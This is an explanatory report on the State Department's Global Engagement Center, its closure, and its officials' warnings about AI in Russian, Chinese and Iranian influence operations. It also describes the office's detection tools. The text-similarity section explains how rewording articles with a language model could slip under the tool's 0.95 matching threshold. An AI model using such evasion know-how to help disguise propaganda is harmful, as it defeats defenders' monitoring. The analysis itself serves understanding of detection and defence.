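# The Global Engagement Center and AI in Foreign Influence Operations

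## The Global Engagement Center and the operations it was set up to counter

The Global Engagement Center (GEC) was a US State Department office that coordinated the federal government's work against foreign propaganda and disinformation. It opened in 2016 and closed in December 2024. In its later years it worked mostly against covert campaigns by Russia, China and Iran to sway opinion in other countries. As those governments began using artificial intelligence, the office had to deal with forged video, invented people and automated accounts as well as planted newspaper stories. The office was small and had no power to remove anything from the internet, and by 2024 the House Republicans who oversaw it doubted that it should exist.

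### Influence operations, and where AI enters them

An influence operation is an organised effort by a state or its agents to shape opinion in another country, often while hiding who is behind it. Most US agencies take their terms from a lexicon that the National Intelligence Council, a body of senior intelligence analysts, last updated in 2022. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, gives the main terms in its review *Foreign Disinformation* (2024). Disinformation is false or misleading material created or spread to deceive. Misinformation is also false or misleading, but the person spreading it need not mean any harm. Propaganda can be true, and its author uses it to try to influence an audience in the author's own interest. The GEC's mandate covered propaganda as well as disinformation, which later caused trouble because Americans have a constitutional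 right to read foreign propaganda.

Many influence techniques do not require AI. According to the GEC, Russians wrote material and sent it to chosen editors in Latin America, who reworked it, translated it and published it as though it had originated there. DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and probably had Russian backing, claimed in November 2023 that Ukraine's president had bought two yachts with American aid money. Chinese operators used "flooding", filling search results and hashtags with unrelated posts until a subject Beijing dislikes was hard to find.

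AI can do three jobs in operations like these, and people who say that a government "uses AI" may mean any of them. The first is making content. Generative AI, software that produces new text, images, audio or video from patterns in its training data, can write the article about the yachts or fake the recording that seems to prove it. A deepfake is an image, recording or video made this way that passes for real. The second job is inventing people, each with a name, a home town, a set of opinions and a face that belongs to no real person. The third is running accounts, with software doing the posting, liking and reposting that employees would otherwise do. Programs that imitate human activity in this way are called bots, and a bot farm is a system for creating and running many of them at once.

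The three can be used separately. A simple script can run a thousand accounts without any generative AI, and a human troll can post a deepfake by hand. They also leave different traces. Officials at the Department of Homeland Security told GAO that identical posts from several accounts within a few nanoseconds may point to bots, and that an account claiming to belong to a student from Des Moines is probably fake if its internet address is in China. Neither clue helps much in detecting a forged video. The first clue also becomes less useful once generative AI can word every post differently, which is one reason people worry more about the combination than about any one of the three.

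### From counterterrorism to state propaganda

The GEC began as a counterterrorism body. In *Executive Order 13721*, President Barack Obama (2016) directed the secretary of state to create it to coordinate government communications "directed at foreign audiences abroad" against the messaging of the Islamic State, al Qaeda and other violent extremists. It was the fourth State Department centre of its kind in ten years. *Global Engagement Center*, a 2017 Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, traces these centres back to the Counterterrorism Communication Center of 2006.

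Within the year, Congress widened the GEC's mandate from terrorist messaging to propaganda and disinformation by foreign states and non-state groups. It did so in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2017, which became law on 23 December 2016. The defence act for fiscal year 2019 strengthened the wording. The final text, a note in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title, made it the GEC's purpose to "direct, lead, synchronize, integrate, and coordinate" federal efforts to recognise, understand, expose and counter such campaigns where they aimed to undermine the United States or its allies. It lists eleven functions, including tracking false narratives abroad, spotting new trends in foreign propaganda, sharing technology between agencies, making grants to outside groups and measuring the office's own results. None of them mentions AI, though the function of identifying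 "current and emerging trends" is clearly broad enough to cover it. None gives the GEC authority to order a post taken down in any country. Congress also set the GEC to end eight years after the 2016 act.

The GEC's funding came slowly. Its immediate predecessor had about $6 million in fiscal 2015, and the GEC itself had about $16 million in 2016 and an estimated $32 million in 2017. The 2016 act allowed the Pentagon to transfer up to $60 million more to the GEC in each of the next two fiscal years. By August 2017, the Congressional Research Service noted, the secretary of state had reportedly not requested the extra money, which annoyed the law's sponsors, Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat.

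The office is usually described as having a staff of about 120 and a base budget of $61 million, the figures FedScoop's *Can the Global Engagement Center make the case for itself?* reported in late 2024. The State Department inspector general's *Inspection of the Global Engagement Center* (2022) counted 167 people, 117 of them contractors, and a fiscal 2020 budget of $74.26 million. Congress had directly appropriated only $60 million of that, so the apparent drop may be due as much to differences in what each source counted as to any real shrinkage.

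An office of this size may not have been able to "direct" the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Termination of the State Department’s Global Engagement Center* (2024), the inspector general found that in practice it supported other agencies' work rather than leading it, partly because rival efforts elsewhere in government had more money. When the inspectors visited, the office had also lacked a presidentially appointed head for nearly half its existence. James Rubin, who later spoke publicly about AI as a threat, took over as special envoy after they had reported.

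### Audiences abroad, and who covered the rest

GEC officials told GAO that they concentrated on disinformation that starts abroad and targets foreign audiences. But the purpose clause of the 2016 act covers foreign efforts to influence the policies of the United States itself, which could be read to include a Russian deepfake meant for voters in Ohio. Older spending laws set firmer limits. Under a 1998 provision in the same title of the U.S. Code, public diplomacy funds "shall not be used to influence public opinion in the United States", with narrow exceptions, and some of the GEC's grant money came from those funds. A 1987 law forbids spending any foreign affairs money to influence the outcome of an American election.

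So when AI-made content aimed at American voters became a concern in 2024, the GEC was the wrong office to respond. It normally countered false stories by exposing them publicly and helping others publish true ones, and doing that for an American audience during a campaign would have conflicted with those restrictions. The GEC could expose a Russian deepfake aimed at Moldovans, but responding to a similar one aimed at voters in Michigan was someone else's responsibility.

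That someone else was several agencies:

- The FBI, part of the Justice Department, was the lead agency for investigating foreign influence operations and ran a Foreign Influence Task Force. Justice Department prosecutors could bring charges or go to court to seize the infrastructure behind an operation.
- US Cyber Command, the military's command for operations in cyberspace, disrupted hostile cyber activity that supported disinformation. The Cyber National Mission Force is its unit for acting against foreign hackers and similar adversaries.
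- The Foreign Malign Influence Center, under the Director of National Intelligence, pulled together all the intelligence on the subject. Its founding law, unlike the GEC's practice, was about influence on American policy and on public opinion inside the United States, and its staff led the intelligence agencies' work on election threats.

The Department of Homeland Security also contributed, mainly by teaching state and local election officials what to look out for. The GEC handled the overseas work, which consisted of analysis, public exposure, grants, and diplomacy with governments facing the same campaigns. It joined the other agencies in some operations, including one against a Russian bot farm.

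### The censorship dispute

The fight that ended the GEC was about Americans' speech and had little to do with AI. The fullest statement of the Republican case is a July 2024 letter from the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) to Secretary of State Antony Blinken. Michael McCaul, the committee's chairman, signed it with Brian Mast, who chaired its oversight subcommittee, and Darrell Issa, a member of that subcommittee. They argued that the GEC had contributed to censorship in the United States through the people and groups it associated with.

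Much of the complaint was about grants. The GEC had funded the Global Disinformation Index, a British group that sells advertisers a list of news sites it rates as high-risk, and NewsGuard, an American firm with a similar product. Conservative outlets said the ratings cost them revenue, and two of them, The Daily Wire and The Federalist, sued the State Department in 2023. The grant that drew the most attention was a small one of $100,000 to the Index in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Biden official grilled by GOP over conservative ‘disinformation’ blacklist group funding*.

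During the 2020 election, the GEC sent reports, or "tickets", to the Election Integrity Partnership, a research coalition that tracked false claims about the vote and passed some of them to social media companies. The plaintiffs in the lawsuit *Missouri v. Biden* alleged that the GEC had used the partnership to get posts by Americans taken down.

The department denied all of it. In May 2024, Blinken said there was no merit to the allegation that the GEC censored conservatives. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the office worked against disinformation overseas and took steps "to exclude U.S. person data from our searches". A department memo, quoted with some scorn in Racket News' *Interview on Unherd*, said that the GEC funded no programmes in the United States and had never tried to moderate content on social media.

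These answers address only part of the charge. The GEC's foreign mandate and data filter are relevant to the claim that its own analysts looked for Americans to silence, and the committee's letter does not document a case of that. Stanford University's lawyers said that the GEC's tickets concerned foreign propaganda, mostly Russian. But the committee also objected to the GEC giving money and standing to groups that rated American outlets on their own initiative, and a promise to work only overseas does not answer that objection. The GEC said its support for the Index went only to work on disinformation abroad. The three congressmen replied that money is fungible, and that they would find the funding unacceptable even if none of it reached the domestic work. Some of the GEC's supporters conceded part of this criticism. Mark Montgomery, a former policy director of the Senate Armed Services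 Committee who wanted the GEC to survive, told FedScoop that it had "made a mistake a few years ago with who they did business with" and should admit it.

The courts had not settled the matter by the time of the letter. A district judge in *Missouri v. Biden* issued a preliminary order against the State Department and others, but an appeals court reversed the part that applied to the department. In June 2024 the Supreme Court threw out the rest because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether anyone's rights had been violated. The committee was still asking for the tickets, which outsiders would need to check either side's account.

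The same three congressmen also made a complaint that did not depend on the censorship allegations, which was that the GEC added little. They wrote that its reports "mirror what think tanks have said for years" and that the intelligence agencies already covered the subject. As an example, they compared a passage in the GEC's 2023 report on China, about a deal to place favourable articles in an East African newspaper, with a German foundation's 2021 study that had described similar arrangements. They had also asked how the office measured its success and received what they considered a vague reply about "standardized performance indicators".

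The point about measurement is the stronger of these. A government report that repeats what researchers know can still be useful, because an ambassador can show it to a foreign minister with the State Department's name on it, which is hard to do with a classified assessment. The inspector general had praised the GEC's 2020 report on Russian disinformation for helping foreign governments, journalists and academics. But Congress had required the GEC to evaluate its own results, and Carrie Goux, its acting deputy coordinator, conceded to FedScoop that it is difficult to connect online activity to a political outcome. GEC officials pointed to Moldova, where the pro-Western side won in 2024 despite a large Russian campaign. Asked about Georgia, where the ruling party that opponents call pro-Kremlin stayed in power, Goux said the GEC had not been "equally involved". These two elections are weak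 evidence of the GEC's effect, because there is no way of knowing what would have happened without its work.

### Two closures

Supporters tried to save the GEC by writing its critics' demands into law. Proposals attached to the defence bill for fiscal 2025 would have extended the office through fiscal 2031 and required the secretary of state to certify, before funds were released, that it would not fund partisan activity or unconstitutional censorship of domestic speech. Congress left them out of the final act. A stopgap spending bill of 17 December 2024 would have extended the GEC for one more year, but the House dropped that bill, and the one that passed four days later did not include the extension. According to the Congressional Research Service, the GEC's authority expired on 23 December 2024, and the State Department prepared to move its staff and projects to other offices.

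The surviving part of the GEC became the Counter Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference office, or R/FIMI, which had 40 employees according to Truthout's *Rubio Brags He's Championing Free Speech as He Hand-Picks Protesters to Deport* (2025). Marco Rubio, secretary of state in the new Trump administration, closed it on 16 April 2025, after less than four months, saying that the office had worked to "actively silence and censor the voices of Americans". ASIS International (2025), an association of security professionals, noted that Rubio gave no evidence for this. Rubio also said the office cost more than $50 million a year, as The Express Tribune (2025) reported, which is closer to the old GEC's budget than to what one would expect for 40 employees. Both complaints rested on the view, quoted by The Daily Signal, that "the best way to counter disinformation is free speech."

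Opponents of the closure answered that the threat was growing. Free Malaysia Today's *US eliminates unit countering foreign disinformation* (2025) contrasted the decision with experts' warnings about Russian and Chinese campaigns, and Scherling (2025), in *The Downfall of the Global Engagement Center and Disappearing Guardrails Against Disinformation*, treated the closure as the loss of a safeguard. The dispute continued after the office closed, when Rubio suggested publishing its files. In September 2025, Chris Murphy, who had co-sponsored the 2016 law, and another Democratic senator wrote to object that a selective release would promote a "baseless conspiracy theory" about censorship.

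## What its officials said about AI, and how the warnings compare with events

AI was a small part of what the GEC's leaders said in public, and most of those remarks concerned how Russia and China might use it later. The statements are good evidence of what worried officials and how much, but weak evidence of what foreign governments were doing with AI at the time. They also cannot show whether the GEC stopped any of that activity.

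### Rubin and Goux in office

In June 2023, James Rubin was worried about AI translation. He told Ching (2023), a reporter for Voice of America (VOA), the US government's international broadcaster, that a country spreading lies could use AI to put them into a hundred languages instantly. Doing this by hand would take hundreds of people who knew the cultures concerned. His concern was cost and volume, not deepfakes. Rubin also said that the GEC was not using any AI tools he knew of.

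Rubin went further in *Information Warrior*, an interview with the US Northern Command magazine The Watch soon after the Munich Security Conference in February 2024. Asked how Russian and Chinese messaging would change over the next decade, he said he expected adversaries to use AI to "better obscure their authorship" and to run operations at scale that were "more convincing, precise and compelling" than anything then in circulation. He said generative AI was already making their content more realistic, and that tracing campaigns back to their "hidden hands" would get harder. He gave no examples. He wanted all countries to commit to buying and using AI systems responsibly, but this remedy did not fit the threat very well because Russia was unlikely to keep such a promise.

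Buenos Aires Times' *Top US official James Rubin* (2024), an interview from his visit to Argentina that April, does not mention AI. Rubin talked about two Russian firms, the Social Design Agency and Structura, which he said Moscow was paying to find people who would mislead Latin Americans about the war in Ukraine. He also complained that China gave newspapers in small countries a free news service on condition that they used no other. Neither method needs AI, and he seems to have been thinking more about them than about AI.

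AI also got little attention in *Guarding the Ballot*, a Council on Foreign Relations panel discussion held in Washington in early May 2024. Rubin was proudest of having exposed a Russian plan to discredit Western medicine in Africa before it got going. AI came up only in the last question, when Henri Barkey of Lehigh University pointed out that nobody had mentioned it. Rubin replied briefly that the leading AI companies had come to the government with their concerns and were much more willing to work with it than the social media companies had been. That gave him some hope that AI would be "a little less dangerous than it would otherwise be".

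In November 2024, weeks before the GEC closed, Heilweil and Johnson asked its acting deputy coordinator, Carrie Goux, whether AI had played a part in the Kremlin's campaign in Africa (*Global Engagement Center leader talks disinformation, technology and reauthorization*). Goux answered that such networks used "all sorts of new and emerging technologies" in very dangerous ways. She said technology let narratives move more quickly and let foreign actors pass them to local distributors in ways that were "not only fast and nefarious, but also hidden". She did not say whether AI was one of the technologies, perhaps because she was not free to or because the campaign had not used it. The GEC was not yet able to work on audio and video, so it was badly placed to judge how much deepfakes mattered.

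### Bateman's objection

Between them, Rubin and Goux claimed that AI would make influence operations cheaper, larger, more realistic and harder to trace. At the May 2024 panel, Jon Bateman, a technology specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, doubted that realism mattered much. He said research did not clearly show that realistic or personalised content persuades people. He added that the "stop the steal" movement, which held that Donald Trump had won the 2020 election, had needed no convincing video, and that studies had found narrowly targeted political adverts only a little more effective than ordinary ones. Bateman was more worried that AI companies would take revenue from news organisations, as social media had.

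This is a good objection to the claim about realism, but it does little to weaken the other claims. A fake article that is no more persuasive than a human-written one is still useful if it costs almost nothing to produce and nobody can tell who made it.

Rubin, who spoke after Bateman, did not respond to the objection. He had answered a broader version of it earlier in the meeting, when the moderator asked whether people were hyping disinformation in general. He said there might be some exaggeration at home, but that in Africa, Latin America and Asia "we are underplaying it", and that the government still had no formal assessment of the damage. Bateman largely agreed that foreign disinformation could do serious harm abroad, but he disputed that it drove American politics.

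Rubin's evidence of harm abroad was thin. He pointed out that much of the global South would not side with Ukraine, and said "we just know in our gut" that this was the result of Russian and Chinese spending on information. He acknowledged that colonialism and resentment of American foreign policy might also be part of the reason. Either could explain much of this reluctance without Russian influence, and a gut feeling is not enough to separate the causes.

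### The 2024 elections

The American election that autumn was an early test of the warnings. In late September, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported in its *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024) that Russia and Iran were using generative AI to try to influence the vote. It said AI was helping them "improve and accelerate" parts of their operations but had not revolutionised those operations. An official who briefed reporters called AI an "accelerant" and said that Russia had produced more AI content about the election than any other foreign actor, Connecticut Public (2024) reported.

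Rubin's warning about cost held up well. Fifteen months after he raised translation, officials mentioned it as one of the improvements, according to CyberScoop. His warning about realism was less accurate. The same officials said that Russia, China and Iran were lagging in making material that could fool existing detection tools. The danger depended partly on whether foreign actors could get round AI tools' restrictions unnoticed and develop sophisticated tools of their own. An official quoted in The Washington Times (2024) said these actors were behind in every area that mattered. Cait Conley, an adviser at the federal agency responsible for election security, told VOA that generative AI would not "fundamentally introduce new threats" to the election.

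How well Russia hid its use of AI is much harder to check, because the agencies could describe only the operations they had found. Russia might have been poor at hiding it, or the agencies might have found only the clumsier attempts.

In late October, ODNI's *Election Security Update* (2024) predicted a rise in social media posts as the vote approached, some of them probably AI-made. It also attributed to Russia a fabricated story that the Democratic vice-presidential candidate had broken the law earlier in his career. Analysts had found signs of manipulation in the media behind that story, but those signs alone do not show that AI was used, because media can be manipulated without it.

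Researchers outside government came to similar conclusions. In *Apocalypse later?*, an Atlantic Council report, Jackson and Conroy (2024) found that few deepfakes had had the impact observers feared and that people treated most of them more like memes than evidence. They cited an August 2024 report in which Microsoft said that many foreign actors had tried AI and then gone back to older tricks, such as simple edits, misleading captions and trusted logos on false information.

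Their interviews and survey of experts suggest why. Making more content does not get it more attention. Political text messages seemed to work in 2020, when they were fairly new, but by 2024 many people treated them as spam. Better wording may not help much either. In one study, headlines written by GPT-3, a language model from 2020, did slightly worse than human ones unless a person edited them lightly, though this is weak evidence about today's far stronger models. One expert thought AI's role in a campaign to discourage voters would be minimal, because "an office of one hundred wage workers" in Russia or China could do the job. This is true, but it rather supports Rubin's original point, since AI lets Russia do the job without paying those workers.

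Some operations did use AI in this routine way. In September 2024 the Justice Department seized 32 web domains from Doppelganger, a Russian operation that imitated news sites such as the Washington Post and promoted some of its pages with AI-made adverts. In August 2024, Trump claimed that Kamala Harris had used AI to fake the crowd at one of her rallies. The crowd was real, but the existence of deepfakes had made the accusation easier to believe, an effect that neither Rubin nor Goux had warned about in these interviews.

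The 2024 election counts against the more alarming predictions about realism, but it is a less useful test of what AI could do in the places where the GEC worked. Duffy and Ware (2024), writing in the last week of the campaign, thought domestic extremism and distrust were greater dangers than foreign interference or AI. The United States also has a large national press that will quickly debunk a fake of a presidential candidate. Some of the experts whom Jackson and Conroy consulted expected AI fakes to do more damage in local races, where few reporters are left to check them. A small country with a weak press may be in a similar position.

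### Rubin's warnings after leaving office

Rubin's tone was darker after the GEC closed. In September 2025 the State Department withdrew from GEC-led agreements with European governments on identifying and exposing foreign disinformation. The Decoder's *The State Department is withdrawing from anti-disinformation pacts with European partners* described this as the last step in shutting the programme down. Rubin called the withdrawal a "unilateral act of disarmament" and said that AI "is only going to multiply the risks" of information warfare, according to The Independent (2025). Darren Beattie, the acting under-secretary for public diplomacy, replied that the GEC had been "woefully and embarrassingly ineffective on its own terms", according to Euromaidan Press' *Trump administration ends Biden-era anti-disinformation pact with European allies* (2025). Both could be right, since the threat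 could be growing even if the GEC had been bad at countering it.

Rubin made the case at greater length in a *Foreign Affairs* essay with Darjan Vujica. Detector Media's *Artificial intelligence is intensifying the disinformation war* dates the essay to 19 November 2025, and Vandenbroeck reproduces it in *AI Is Supercharging Disinformation Warfare*. Their central argument is that AI removes most of the work of writing, translating and targeting material, which propagandists have always needed people to do. Rubin and Vujica compared the old operations to battleships, which are dangerous but easy to spot, and the new ones to cheap drones that adapt to each target. They wanted a successor to the GEC, formal channels between the government and AI laboratories, and the kind of full intelligence assessment Rubin had said was missing in 2024.

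The essay opens with an incident from June 2025, when someone posing as Secretary of State Marco Rubio contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress over Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and sent voice memos that imitated him. The State Department warned its diplomats by cable in early July, according to a Baruch College course blog (2025) citing press reports, but nobody knew who was responsible. Months later, Rubin and Vujica still blamed "unknown actors".

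The incident shows that AI could produce a voice good enough for someone to try it on a foreign minister, but not that a state was behind it. A private message to a handful of officials is also closer to fraud or espionage than to propaganda. The harm that Rubin and Vujica described might have followed if nobody had caught the lie.

GoLaxy, a Chinese company, is better evidence of what a state might want. In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University revealed that it had used AI to build profiles of at least 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures. In The Cipher Brief's *What Beijing Calls Open, Washington Should Call an Operation* (2026), the Vanderbilt team describes spending months going through the internal documents of the firm, which has ties to the Chinese state. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) quotes General Paul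 Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency who now directs a Vanderbilt institute, as saying that propagandists could now work "at a scale that we've never seen before".

Rubin and Vujica wrote only that the data in the profiles "could be used" to create convincing personas and to tailor messages to the followers of each public figure. They said GoLaxy had demonstrated its aims in campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan, but did not claim that it had run one in the United States. A company's internal documents are good evidence of what it was trying to build, but they may exaggerate what it had built.

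Their most dramatic example was Romania, where a little-known pro-Russian candidate, Calin Georgescu, won the first round of the 2024 presidential election and the Constitutional Court then annulled the result. They described a campaign that Romanian intelligence linked to Russia and that used deepfakes, tens of thousands of AI-powered bot accounts and payments to hundreds of influencers. Because these tactics were used at the same time, it is hard to isolate the effect of AI. Paying influencers does not require it, and the annulment does not show how many votes the bots moved, if any. Several of the essay's other cases are not clearly foreign operations. It cites El Salvador's own government, anti-Muslim images circulating in India, and a cloned voice of Sudan's former leader, without naming a foreign sponsor for any of them.

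Rubin and Vujica also cited "Uncle Spam", a Chinese-linked operation that used AI to invent people who argued several sides of American disputes, such as tariffs. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, found the operation and removed its accounts. This partly supports Rubin's 2024 statement that AI companies were willing to help, though their help has not stopped influence operations from using their tools.

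### How states were using AI by 2026

By October 2026, Russia, China and Iran were using ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude to plan large propaganda campaigns as well as write the material, according to Drozdiak (2026), in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*. Her sources were independent researchers and people familiar with American intelligence, who could not yet say whether those governments were using the same methods against the midterm elections. This goes a little beyond Rubin's early warning about translation, because AI now also helps choose audiences and tactics, work that used to need experienced staff.

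A Russia-linked operation exposed in 2026 used ChatGPT to invent a research institute, complete with papers, an index and a list of real experts who had never agreed to appear on it. In the past, a front like that would have needed several competent writers. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reported in September that the operation's posts reached few people. This is much what Jackson and Conroy's experts had expected in 2024, that AI would make production easy but distribution would remain hard.

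AI chatbots may offer a way round that problem. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-made accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the false claims from the video, which had links to Russia, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

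Rubin argued at the May 2024 meeting that labels matter. A Bulgarian who hears that the United States has biological weapons in Ukraine might believe it, he said, but would take it differently on hearing that *Russia says* so. A chatbot that repeats a Russian story as fact removes that label, though unlike in the concealment Rubin described, the Russians don't have to hide anything. The Talarico episode does not show how many voters saw the chatbots' answers or whether any changed their minds.

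The best recent attempt to measure effects suggests that changing minds may not be the main aim. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) describes a Clemson University study of Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that spreads invented stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The researchers tracked the stories through social media and into Google searches because they think Russia now mostly tries to change what people talk about. If they are right, Bateman's doubts about persuasion matter less, because a story can succeed without convincing anyone. But searching for a story shows curiosity rather than belief, and it doesn't show what AI added. Anne Applebaum told the panel in May 2024 that the invented story about Zelensky's yachts had reached the US Senate, and the pictures that went with it were of other people's yachts.

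## What its AI tools and internal documents show

James Rubin said in June 2023 that he knew of no AI tools in use at the GEC, but its analysts had been using them for at least two years. In April 2021 Daniel Kimmage, then the acting head, described the office's "AI Toolbox" at a public event, according to Nextgov's *How State's Disinformation-Fighting Arm Uses Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He said it helped analysts spot coordinated activity in a growing mass of public data. Rubin may have been thinking of generative AI. FedScoop reported that even in late 2024 the GEC's tools did not include large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT. The tools were older, narrower programs, mostly for sorting and matching other people's posts.

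The State Department's public list of its AI uses describes these programs, as do GEC reports and slides that FedScoop obtained through public records requests. These records are good evidence of what the GEC had and what it wanted to build. They don't include test results, so the only clues to how well the tools worked are the numbers in the GEC's own studies.

### The tools on the State Department's list

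The State Department's *AI Inventory*, in a copy from 28 December 2024, has nine entries under "R", the department's code for the under secretary who oversaw the GEC. Only three name the GEC: SentiBERTIQ, TOPIQ and Text Similarity. The entries for a deepfake detector, image clustering and Louvain community detection give only "R". The GEC's slides mention a custom detector for synthetic faces and image clustering, so those two were almost certainly its tools. Louvain was probably a GEC tool too, since GEC analysts mapped networks of accounts, but other offices under the same official could have used it.

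The list also changed without explanation. In 2024 the department removed nine items and moved a handful of others to a different bureau, according to FedScoop's *State Department trims several uses from public AI inventory*. About a week earlier, the White House budget office had issued draft guidance telling agencies to keep retired uses on the list and mark them as retired. Some deletions only removed duplicates, but others removed whole projects, such as a system for testing Facebook adverts that may have had nothing to do with the GEC. A tool's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that the GEC never had it, and the bureau listed for a tool may not be the one that built it.

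SentiBERTIQ estimated the sentiment of a text, such as whether it was positive or negative. It used a multilingual version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. Developers trained the model further to predict the sentiment labels on 2.2 million tweets in English, Spanish, Arabic and Chinese. The tweets' languages did not include Russian or Persian, although Russia and Iran were two of the GEC's three main concerns. A multilingual model can apply some of what it learns to other languages, but it usually makes more mistakes in them. The user got a spreadsheet with a sentiment and a confidence interval for each document. The sentiment doesn't measure truth, so an honest angry post and a dishonest one can get the same score.

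TOPIQ sorted documents by subject, using a method called latent Dirichlet allocation. The analyst chooses how many topics to look for. The algorithm treats every document as a mix of topics, each with some words that are more likely to appear than others, and searches for the topics that best account for the words in the collection. It might group "laboratory", "virus" and "Pentagon" together and give a post an 80% probability of belonging to that group. The algorithm does not name the group, so an analyst has to read some of the posts to find out that they are about an invented bioweapons programme.

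Image clustering did something similar for pictures. A neural network turned each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images got similar numbers, and a second program grouped the closest ones. This works well for following one picture across many accounts, including cropped copies. GEC staff noted in their slides that the method cannot be used to verify whether a picture shows what its caption claims.

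Louvain works on a map of accounts and the links between them, such as retweets. It starts with every account in its own group. It then moves accounts into their neighbours' groups whenever the move leaves more links inside groups than chance would produce, merges each group into a single point and repeats the process. This produces communities whose members interact mostly with one another. Troll networks and the supporters of a football club both fit this pattern.

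### Matching copied text

Text similarity was the tool Carrie Goux chose to talk about in November 2024, and it is the one whose workings are easiest to follow. The GEC measured how alike two texts were by their cosine similarity. The method turns each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and measures the angle between the two vectors:

cosine similarity = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

The simplest way to make the vectors is to count words. The claims "Zelensky bought two yachts" and "Zelensky bought two villas" contain five different words: Zelensky, bought, two, yachts and villas. The first claim becomes (1,1,1,1,0) and the second (1,1,1,0,1). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the products gives 3. Each vector has a length of 2, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so the similarity is 3 / (2 × 2), or 0.75. An exact copy scores 1, and two texts with no words in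 common score 0.

The user then has to decide what score counts as a match. The Global Engagement Center's *Regarding Xinjiang, Overseas Mandarin Outlets in Southeast Asia Usually Provide Attribution* (2021) set the threshold at 0.95, because articles on the same subject tend to share words even when nobody has copied. The yachts and villas example would not have matched. Longer texts can still match after a few changes. In a passage of 60 different words, someone could replace three and still score 57/60, which is exactly 0.95. Replacing a fourth would put the passage below the threshold.

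This suggests that AI could defeat the tool by rewording articles. A language model can reword a whole article in seconds, keeping the story but changing far more than four words in 60. Whether this would work depends on how the tool turned text into numbers, which the GEC did not publish. If it counted words, rewording would lower the scores sharply. If it used a model like BERT, which can give similar numbers to sentences with similar meanings, a reworded article might still score high.

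Goux told Heilweil and Johnson that foreign actors were already "making changes to text to avoid detection" and that the GEC's tools "could identify that activity". She gave no figures. The claim is believable for light editing, and the GEC had improved the tool since 2021 to also consider when posts appeared. Two loosely similar articles are more suspicious if they come out within minutes of each other. It is unknown whether the tool could catch thorough rewriting by AI. The GEC could have lowered the threshold to catch more of it, but that would have brought back the chance matches the threshold was meant to remove.

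In the Xinjiang study, the tool was useful for narrowing down what people had to read. Analysts compared 6,901 articles from Chinese state media with 2,038 from 27 Chinese-language outlets in Southeast Asia, and the tool left them with 39 articles from those outlets that closely matched state media. Of these, 36 credited a Chinese source in some way, and only three hid the connection or failed to mention it. Several of the matches were routine counts of Covid cases. The analysts warned that reprinting such figures did not make an outlet a proxy for Beijing, and noted that one of the outlets had also published articles sympathetic to protesters in Hong Kong. Data problems excluded 55 of the 82 outlets the analysts knew of, so the true number of unattributed articles may be higher. Still, the GEC deserves credit for reporting a result that did not fit the usual story of hidden Chinese placement.

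A second study from the same month is harder to defend. The Global Engagement Center's *AfD Party, AfD Politicians, and Other Far-Right News Outlets Post More Frequently* (2021) compared 4,510 posts by the far-right party Alternative for Germany, its politicians and sympathetic news sites. It found 5,121 pairs with identical or nearly identical text. A single Facebook page that kept asking for followers and donations accounted for 5,027 of them. Most of the remaining 94 came from the party repeating its own politicians, or from politicians and news sites posting the same thing on several platforms. All parties do this. The study named no foreign sponsor behind the posts, so it was closer to monitoring an ally's election campaign than to uncovering a foreign operation.

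The tool could also show a lack of coordination. The Global Engagement Center's *Holocaust Distortion and Denial Content Spreads Through Diffuse Accounts and Fringe Authors* (2022) combined text and image matching across three platforms and 12 languages. It concluded that the people who created this material worked alone or in very small groups.

### Detecting synthetic faces

The GEC's deepfake detector was designed only to assess whether the face in a profile picture belonged to a real person. At the time, most fake profile faces came from generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN has two neural networks that compete in training. One produces faces, the other is trained to tell them from photographs, and both improve until the fakes are hard to spot. Free websites offered these generated faces to anyone.

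A detector is a separate network. Developers train it on many faces labeled real or fake until it can predict the labels. It then scores each new face, and the user sets the score above which a face counts as fake. A lower cut-off catches more fakes but also mislabels more real faces.

The GEC did not publish which patterns its detector relied on, but its analysts explained what they looked for when they checked the results by hand, in papers released with its *Synthetic Media Overview* (2024). GAN faces often had mismatched earrings, broken spectacle frames or detached hair. Their eyes were always in nearly the same position, because developers centre the training photographs on the face. When the analysts overlaid five pro-Kremlin profile pictures, the eyes lined up.

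Checking by hand matters because fakes are rare, so even a small error rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 accounts have fake faces, and that a detector catches 95% of the fakes but also wrongly flags 5% of the real faces. It will flag 95 fakes and 495 of the 9,900 real faces, so only about 16% of its 590 flags will be right.

The GEC's October 2022 study examined 33,491 accounts that promoted the Cuban government, of which 14,062 had a profile picture with a face that the detector could assess. The detector flagged 61 faces, and analysts confirmed 33 of them as fake. If the analysts were right, the detector wrongly flagged 28 real faces out of about 14,000, or 0.2%. At the 5% rate in the made-up example, it would have wrongly flagged roughly 700. The study does not show how many fake faces the detector missed, because it does not report any check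 of the 14,001 faces that were not flagged. The GEC acknowledged that the detector could miss images from more sophisticated generators.

### What the fake faces were doing

The released studies cover Twitter accounts concerned with Russia, Ukraine, Cuba and Nicaragua between 2020 and 2022, and fake faces were rare in every study. Among more than 50,000 accounts that discussed Ukraine in the days before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, analysts found 25 that used them, or about 0.05%. The share in the Cuban networks was 0.1%.

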